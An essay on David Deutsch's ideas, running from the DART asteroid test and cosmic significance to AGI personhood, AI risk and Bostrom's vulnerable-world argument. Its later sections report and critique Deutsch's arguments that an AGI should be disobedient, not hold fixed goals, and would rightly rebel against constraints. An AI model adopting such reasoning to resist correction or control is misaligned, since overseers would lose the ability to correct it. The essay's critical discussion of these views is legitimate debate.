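NASA has since tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 170 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, measured the change by radar and by timing the dips in brightness when one asteroid passed into the other's shadow. The orbit had shortened from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes, a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. The spacecraft's momentum alone would have accounted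 for only about seven minutes. Most of the rest came from the recoil as debris flew off the asteroid.

Four years later, the Hera spacecraft photographed the damage. Lea (2026), in *Hera spacecraft gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*, reports a crater spanning the asteroid's entire width. ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* describes one whole side of Dimorphos as flattened.

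DART supports Deutsch's prediction without quite fulfilling it, because neither asteroid was heading for Earth. The spacecraft weighed about 600 kilograms and moved a body roughly seven million times as heavy. A stray boulder of the same mass and speed could have done as much, but it would have hit the asteroid only by chance, whereas people aimed DART.

The test also shows how much deflecting an asteroid depends on early warning. In March 2026 NASA announced that the impact had changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds. Over ten years that adds up to about 0.7 seconds, or roughly 20 kilometres along their path, a small distance compared with Earth's diameter of nearly 13,000 kilometres. An asteroid like Dimorphos on its own would be easier to deflect, since the crash changed its speed by a few millimetres per second, about two hundred times the change for the pair,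 but it might still take two or three decades to drift by the radius of the Earth. With thirty years' notice we may already know enough to deflect such an asteroid with one spacecraft of this kind, but with two years' notice we could not.

Deutsch still uses the 2005 talk as a starting point. In *David Deutsch: The Era of Man, Popper, and Western Civilization*, a conversation in his Oxford garden, he and the podcaster Arjun Khemani spent about five minutes on "Chemical scum that dream of distant quasars", then discussed "the era of man" and how people are unlike any other force of nature. Deutsch had taken the same step in 2019, when he called the next cosmological era the Anthropocene.

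### Power and value

Even if people could one day rearrange the Galaxy, it is not obvious that this would make them matter. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane thinks that causal power is the wrong test. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), he quotes the same remark by Hawking and agrees with Deutsch that our size is irrelevant, since pain is as bad in a vast empty hall as in a cupboard. But he distinguishes value from significance. To be significant, a thing must have or bring about enough value to deserve attention, and how much attention it deserves depends on what other valuable things exist. Its cosmic significance is the attention it merits when literally everything is taken into account.

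The size of the universe then matters much less than what it contains. Kahane argues that dead matter has no value of its own, or far less than sentient life. If Earth has the only life in the universe, then life here is the only thing that matters anywhere, and we have immense cosmic significance. If there are many other civilisations, our significance is "massively diluted". Nobody knows which is true. In either case, significance does not require moving galaxies, and even a supernova has none if it makes no difference to anything of value.

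The philosophers David Benatar and Nicholas Hughes object that nothing can be important on the cosmic scale without large effects on that scale. Kahane replies in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that a part can affect the value of a whole without causing anything to happen in the rest of it. If all the good and bad in the universe is on one planet, then how well the universe goes depends on how things go there, even if nobody ever leaves it.

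Deutsch's argument supports the causal importance of people, and also their explanatory importance, since he says that nobody can understand people's behaviour "without understanding everything of fundamental importance". It doesn't show that people are valuable, because a civilisation that destroyed stars for fun would be as important in his sense as one that cured every disease. Deutsch does believe that right and wrong are objective, which is a reply to anyone who dismisses our values as mere facts about scum. But Kahane shows that whether value is objective is a separate question from how significant we are, because something can be objectively valuable and still be a tiny part of all the value there is.

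The two arguments can be combined. Kahane accepts that with greater causal powers we could make more difference to things that matter, and Deutsch gives reasons to think that our powers could become very great. They still disagree about other civilisations, which Kahane thinks would make humanity less significant. Deutsch is talking about people in general, so he would count other civilisations as more of the most important thing there is.

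### Truths that we could not understand

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that the universe is stranger than anyone imagines, and even "queerer than we *can* suppose". Richard Dawkins agrees, arguing that our brains, like our senses, evolved to deal with what mattered to our ancestors, so there is no reason to expect them to understand quasars. If they have managed it so far, on this view, we have been lucky and should not expect the luck to last. Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a monkey.

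Deutsch thinks luck is a poor explanation for such a long run of successes in subjects that had nothing to do with survival on the savannah, and that the universality he had argued for in 1997 is a better one. If brains are universal, a cleverer being could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both, as we already do with pencils and computers. He also argues that if a realm we could not explain affected the one we live in, our explanations of familiar things would fail too.

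People understood the tides very well before they knew anything about quarks, which that last argument implies they could not have done. The argument from universality is stronger, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that understanding is a kind of computation. A clerk could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulates a quasar and learn nothing about quasars, and Deutsch himself draws the same distinction between predicting and explaining in his story of the oracle. The second is that a person can find or learn, in a reasonable time, any explanation whose program a brain can run. A home computer is universal too, but it would not finish some programs before the Sun died.

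Dawkins's argument gives no reason to expect a limit to what we can understand, because the same reasoning would have predicted that we could not understand quasars. Deutsch cannot rule one out either. Universality explains why no limit has appeared so far, and makes it reasonable to keep trying.

### Whether the knowledge comes in time

In the New York Times, the philosopher of physics David Albert called the book "brilliant and exhilarating and profoundly eccentric". The biologist Jerry Coyne, who quoted him in Why Evolution Is True's *An intriguing new book* (2011), took its thesis to be that adopting the scientific method was the most transformative thing in the history of the universe, which he thought sounded "a bit overblown". It is overblown as a statement about the past, because science has changed almost nothing beyond the Earth apart from leaving some spacecraft and footprints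 and denting one asteroid. Deutsch's claim is about what people could do later, so it matters a lot whether they survive long enough to do it.

His argument that everything permitted is achievable doesn't predict when it will be achieved, and he doesn't claim it does. He thinks that several earlier societies began to make open-ended progress and then lost it. Had any of them succeeded, he writes, "our species would be exploring the stars by now". In the 2019 talk he says that most generations left nothing new to the next. People had universal minds all that time, so having a universal mind is not enough to produce progress.

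The physicist Michael Berry (2011), who reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education*, retells a story from it in which the knowledge did arrive. In the 1970s a friend of Deutsch's argued that colour television depended on the rare element europium for its red phosphor, and that society would split into those who could afford a set and those who could not. The friend had failed to imagine other kinds of display, such as liquid crystals. The story is slightly too neat, because the fluorescent lamps behind early liquid-crystal screens also used europium, and the world never ran out of it. It is a fair warning against assuming that nobody will invent anything, but one shortage that never came is weak evidence about future shortages.

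Deutsch argues that progress started slowly because most societies suppressed criticism. He contrasts Athens, which was open to new ideas, with Sparta, which was not, and he credits the Enlightenment with making progress last. Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books, welcomed the book's message but called this account "Whig history", a story of the triumph of parochial British ideas and institutions. He wrote that thinkers in China were taking a long view well before Francis Bacon, and that including them would have strengthened Deutsch's case. Dyson has a point, because if several traditions can start this kind of progress, the future does not depend on the survival of one.

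Berry is less reassuring. Scholars in medieval Islamic societies and in earlier Indian cultures made important discoveries in optics and mathematics centuries before anyone in the West, but the innovation later faded. He suggests that brilliant individuals may not have had enough other scientists to work with.

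## 2011 to 2026: AGIs as people, and progress as the way to survive

Nothing in Deutsch's argument for the importance of people requires them to be human, so if progress needs enough people to criticise one another, artificial general intelligences could add to their number. People matter because they create explanations, and if brains are universal computers, as he argued in 1997, a suitable program could create explanations too. Once running, that program would be a person with the same significance as any other. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, he told the writer Sam Harris (2016) that there is no limit to how important we are, and that "we" includes "the ETs and the AIs, if they exist".

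The philosopher John Searle rejected the step from brains to computers because he thought the computer was just one more metaphor for the mind, like the steam engine and the telegraph before it. Deutsch replied in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor. Searle also used to say that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. That objection fails for explanations, since a simulated proof that there are infinitely many primes is a proof, but it may still hold for feelings.

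Harris feared that we might build a mind far cleverer than ours that felt nothing. Deutsch thinks it implausible that anything could be as creative as we are without being conscious. If he is wrong, such a machine would still have all the causal and explanatory importance he claims for people, but Kahane, who finds little or no value in anything that cannot feel, could say that the machine hardly mattered.

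Deutsch's account of significance leaves feeling out. In Conversations with Tyler (2021), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the capacity to suffer, if it is separate from explanation at all, is "not very effective from the perspective of physics". Working out why an asteroid misses the Earth requires mentioning explanations but not suffering. Deutsch also gives AGIs rights because they can explain, but that capacity is less obviously a basis for rights than for physical effects. He argues in the Aeon essay that defining a person by something non-cognitive, such as carbon content, would be racist. But suffering, unlike carbon content, is already a reason for legal protection, since we have laws against cruelty to dogs even though dogs explain nothing on Deutsch's account.

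He also raises questions he does not answer. While two copies of an AGI are executing identical steps, are they one person or two? Is deleting one of them murder? If a rogue programmer creates billions of AGIs, do they all get the vote?

### The right not to play chess

Most software works by never considering most possibilities, and Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) illustrates this with chess engines. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved these engines by confining the search ever more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also play for the most interesting position, invent a new game, or refuse to play.

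Deutsch concludes that nobody can build an AGI by fixing its goals in advance. A goal is an idea, and anyone looking for new explanations must be free to change their ideas, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the search will need. So there is no list of correct outputs to train the program on, and making an AGI would be more like raising a child than programming. He thinks making an AGI that was compelled to play chess would be as immoral as raising a child who could not choose her own path in life. Deutsch wants an AGI to be DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", rather than TOM, the "Totally Obedient Moron", as introductions to computing call the computer.

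When Cowen asked what could go wrong, Deutsch said the main worry was enslavement. He predicted that people will add code to suppress particular thoughts, such as how many paper clips the machine could make today. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns everything it can reach into paper clips because it has no other goal.) Deutsch said this would make the AGI less creative, and its remaining creativity would be as dangerous as before, but the AGI would now have "a legitimate moral justification for rebelling". He had told Harris that if people shackle AIs there will very likely be a slave revolt, "And quite rightly so." His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society, one that welcomes criticism.

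This is a strong argument against suppressing thoughts. A novelist who could not imagine a murder would write worse books and be no less likely to hurt anyone. It is a weaker argument against giving an AGI initial values. Cowen asked whether it would be acceptable to leave AGIs no more enslaved to their preferences than nature has made us, and Deutsch said yes, though he denied that nature had enslaved us. Developers could then give an AGI a strong dislike of hurting people, as evolution gave most of us, provided the AGI could examine and change it. Deutsch has a serious reason for not locking values in place. Our idea of what is good contains mistakes, and a lock would preserve them, as it would have preserved support for slavery if an Athenian of Plato's time had locked his values into a machine.

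Deutsch is less convincing about minds that people do constrain. In 2019 he was reassured by the idea that a mind forced to pursue a single goal copes badly with unforeseen difficulties, so an AGI fixated on making paper clips would be a poor conqueror. In 2021 he warned that enslaved AGIs might be more powerful than their masters. If that warning is right, the earlier reassurance is unreliable. Sergei Korolev worked on rocket engines as a prisoner of the Soviet state and later launched the first satellite for it, so people under coercion can be very inventive, and they do not always rebel.

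### Better values, or only different ones

When Harris pressed him on the paper clips, Deutsch replied that the story depends on the assumption that morality rests on a fundamental goal that nothing can alter, and that knowledge does not work like that. People are born with likes and fears and soon begin to change them. For example, some people learn to jump out of aeroplanes for fun despite an inborn fear of heights. An AGI would start from our culture, since we have no other to give it, and would change its values when it thought it had found better ones.

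People can revise their values without improving them. To persuade Cowen that people can override their instincts, Deutsch cited men who were willing to burn at the stake in Oxford for what he considered a false ideology. (He thought the dispute was about Henry VIII's marriage, but the men were Protestant bishops who died under Henry's daughter Mary.) The people who burned them also had universal minds, as did the prehistoric people whom Deutsch calls "monstrously inhuman in the actual content of their thoughts" and who, by his account, made almost no progress for thousands of centuries.

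Deutsch expects some AGIs to be criminals, and says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". When Harris asked whether some deep principle prevents us from building the nightmare version of AGI, Deutsch said no.

Deutsch claims that an AGI brought up among decent people has no more reason to become an enemy of civilisation than a teenager has. This relies on upbringing, which in humans has help from biology. By common estimates, about one adult in a hundred is a psychopath, and some of them come from ordinary, affectionate families. An AGI would have only the inborn feelings that its makers knew how to give it.

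### Twenty thousand years in a week

In *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch wrote that in every important sense humans and AIs "will never be other than equal". A 2022 post on the blog of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this unconvincing, especially the words "in every important sense". Speed is the obvious difficulty. Harris imagined AGIs no cleverer than we are but a million times faster, which would do nearly 20,000 years of thinking in a week. A lawyer with a century to prepare for a trial would have a large advantage over an equally able lawyer with an afternoon.

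Deutsch answered that our own thinking would speed up too. Before anyone builds a mind that does 20,000 years of thinking in a week, he said, someone will have built one that does a year's thinking in a week, and the same technology will have given us add-ons for our brains. We would stay close enough to the AGIs to adopt their better ideas and argue them out of their worse ones. Harris objected that better chips would speed up a program but not a brain, and that we might need a superintelligent AI to tell us how to connect the two. Deutsch called this combination a bit implausible, but granted it for the sake of argument and compared the AGIs to our own descendants 20,000 years from now, whose values would also seem alien to us. Harris replied that we will never have to live with those descendants, whereas the AGIs would be here and might find another use for our atoms.

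Copying AGIs causes similar problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that nobody could credibly punish an AGI, because it could survive as a backup. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, which the original would have to share with it, and that courts could fine an AGI as they fine us. His reply doesn't address how quickly AGIs could multiply. A human expert takes about 25 years to raise and train, while anyone with a million suitable computers could make a million copies of an artificial expert the same day. The copies would all start with the same opinions and blind spots, so they would be poorly placed to criticize each other.

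The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument against equality. In *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), he argues that the theory of universal explainers is wrong because it cannot explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He made this argument to Deutsch in an interview the same month, *David Deutsch - AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. More than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Patel thinks differences in brain hardware explain both facts.

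Deutsch attributes almost all such differences to software, meaning ideas and culture. He said that the writer Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin and nothing in his brain prevents it, but he will never want it enough to learn it. As for the twins, parents may respond without noticing to some feature that twins share. Patel also described a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch did not think this changed the picture, because no cat can tell a story, and the genetic program that gets a cat onto a branch could also get it to open the door.

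Deutsch has a point about literacy, since about a quarter of the lowest group in that survey were immigrants who may still have been learning English. His explanation of the twins is poor by his own standards, because it relies on an unidentified cause that could be made to fit almost any result. He also doesn't need it, because universal computers can differ in speed and memory, so people could inherit such differences and still be universal. But admitting this would be awkward for him, because if modest differences in hardware affect who can master quantum mechanics in one lifetime, the much larger differences between us and AGIs could matter a great deal.

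### Drawing from the urn

In 2005 Deutsch accepted preventing a disaster when people know it is coming and can avert it for less than it would cost. AI risk is partly known in this sense. Deutsch himself expects that there will be AGI criminals, and he told Harris that knowledge "need only be misused once to end the whole project of humanity". Nobody knows when or how that might happen, but people can still prepare, as they do when they write building codes in earthquake zones. Deutsch objects to the harm that prevention would do, since he thinks that shackling AGIs would be a disaster in itself.

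Deutsch is more flexible about laboratory research. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch would not abandon it, but he said it might be reasonable to research laboratory security first, and called this a problem of scheduling. Asked whether the dangerous work could be forbidden in the meantime, he said "Yes, in principle", though he suspected that a general halt would be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a government could require an AI company to learn how to contain a system before building it.

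Bostrom makes the most general case for caution in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He pictures inventions as balls that people draw from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that devastates the civilisation that invents it for as long as governments cannot reliably stop individuals, or one another, from doing what almost everyone opposes. An example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom does not claim that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks that if it does, protection might require extremely effective policing, with surveillance to match, and strong global governance. He recognises that both could be abused, and he does not recommend halting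 technology altogether.

Deutsch told Patel that each white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge brings new defences. The chance of survival depends on how fast it does so. If each draw carries a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is under one per cent. But if each draw also cuts the risk of the next by a thousandth, the chance never falls below about 37 per cent, however many draws follow. Nobody has measured the real rate, and some discoveries add black balls. Cheap DNA synthesis helps people who make vaccines, but would also help someone who wanted to make a plague.

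Deutsch also argues that stopping progress is dangerous. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide would once have wiped us out, he said, and now "it will just mean higher taxation". That is far too optimistic, since such an asteroid has about 200,000 times the volume of the one that NASA nudged in 2022. He is right that a society which never learned to deflect one would eventually be destroyed, but the danger depends on how long progress stops. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been one in a thousand per century, our ancestors would have had only a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is probably lower. A ten-year delay would then add less than one chance in 10,000 of extinction. Natural disasters are therefore a very weak argument against a pause, though a good reason not to stop for ever. A better argument against a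 pause is that hostile governments might not observe it.

Deutsch doubts that we could end civilisation even if we tried, because a nuclear war would leave survivors who would resolve never to repeat it. That does not answer Bostrom, who counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, as devastation.

### Who chose the problem?

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that research on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, because whatever separates our minds from chimpanzees' must be encoded in a small difference in DNA. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him about a possible test in which a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so and "why it decided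 to work on that". Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and only secondarily about acting on them.

The technology site Windows Central objected that a model could do this without mastering many other subjects. But Deutsch wanted evidence that the model had found a problem of its own and created an explanation to solve it. He was not asking for broad expertise, which most physicists also lack.

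*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Deutsch's idea of a person to argue that language models are not people, because they only remix their training data, whereas people invent explanations that no past data contained. A model that solved quantum gravity would be hard to describe as only remixing, since its training data could not have contained the solution.

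A correct answer would still meet only part of Deutsch's standard, because it may not explain anything. If a computer has checked a very long proof, a reader can know that the theorem is true without understanding why, just as the engineers who consulted Deutsch's oracle knew that their spaceship would explode but not what would cause it. Solving a problem that somebody else has set also doesn't show that a model can choose its own.

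But people often solve problems that somebody else chose. Deutsch told Harris about meeting the physicist Richard Feynman and starting to describe a quantum algorithm that had taken him months to develop. Feynman stopped him, rushed to the blackboard and produced it himself. Solving Deutsch's problem doesn't count against Feynman, because he was capable of having problems of his own. Altman's test can show that a model has this capability only if the model's story is true, and a language model can also write a plausible false one.

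AI that falls short of Deutsch's standard for personhood could still do harm, as any powerful tool can, but he has no moral objection to restraining it. He holds that narrowing the "thoughts" of a present-day AI does it no harm. He does object to restraining a program that is a person, so someone has to recognize when a program is one.

Deutsch expects that we will know an AGI when we see one, and he thinks that testing for one during development may be counterproductive or even immoral. Yet he also writes that prehistoric upbringing "in effect" reduced people to AIs, unable even to consider living differently. If someone had asked one of these people why he did his work, he would probably have said that it was what people did. A model that has worked on a problem because somebody told it to can give no better answer, and on Deutsch's account that answer wouldn't show whether the model was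 a tool or a slave.
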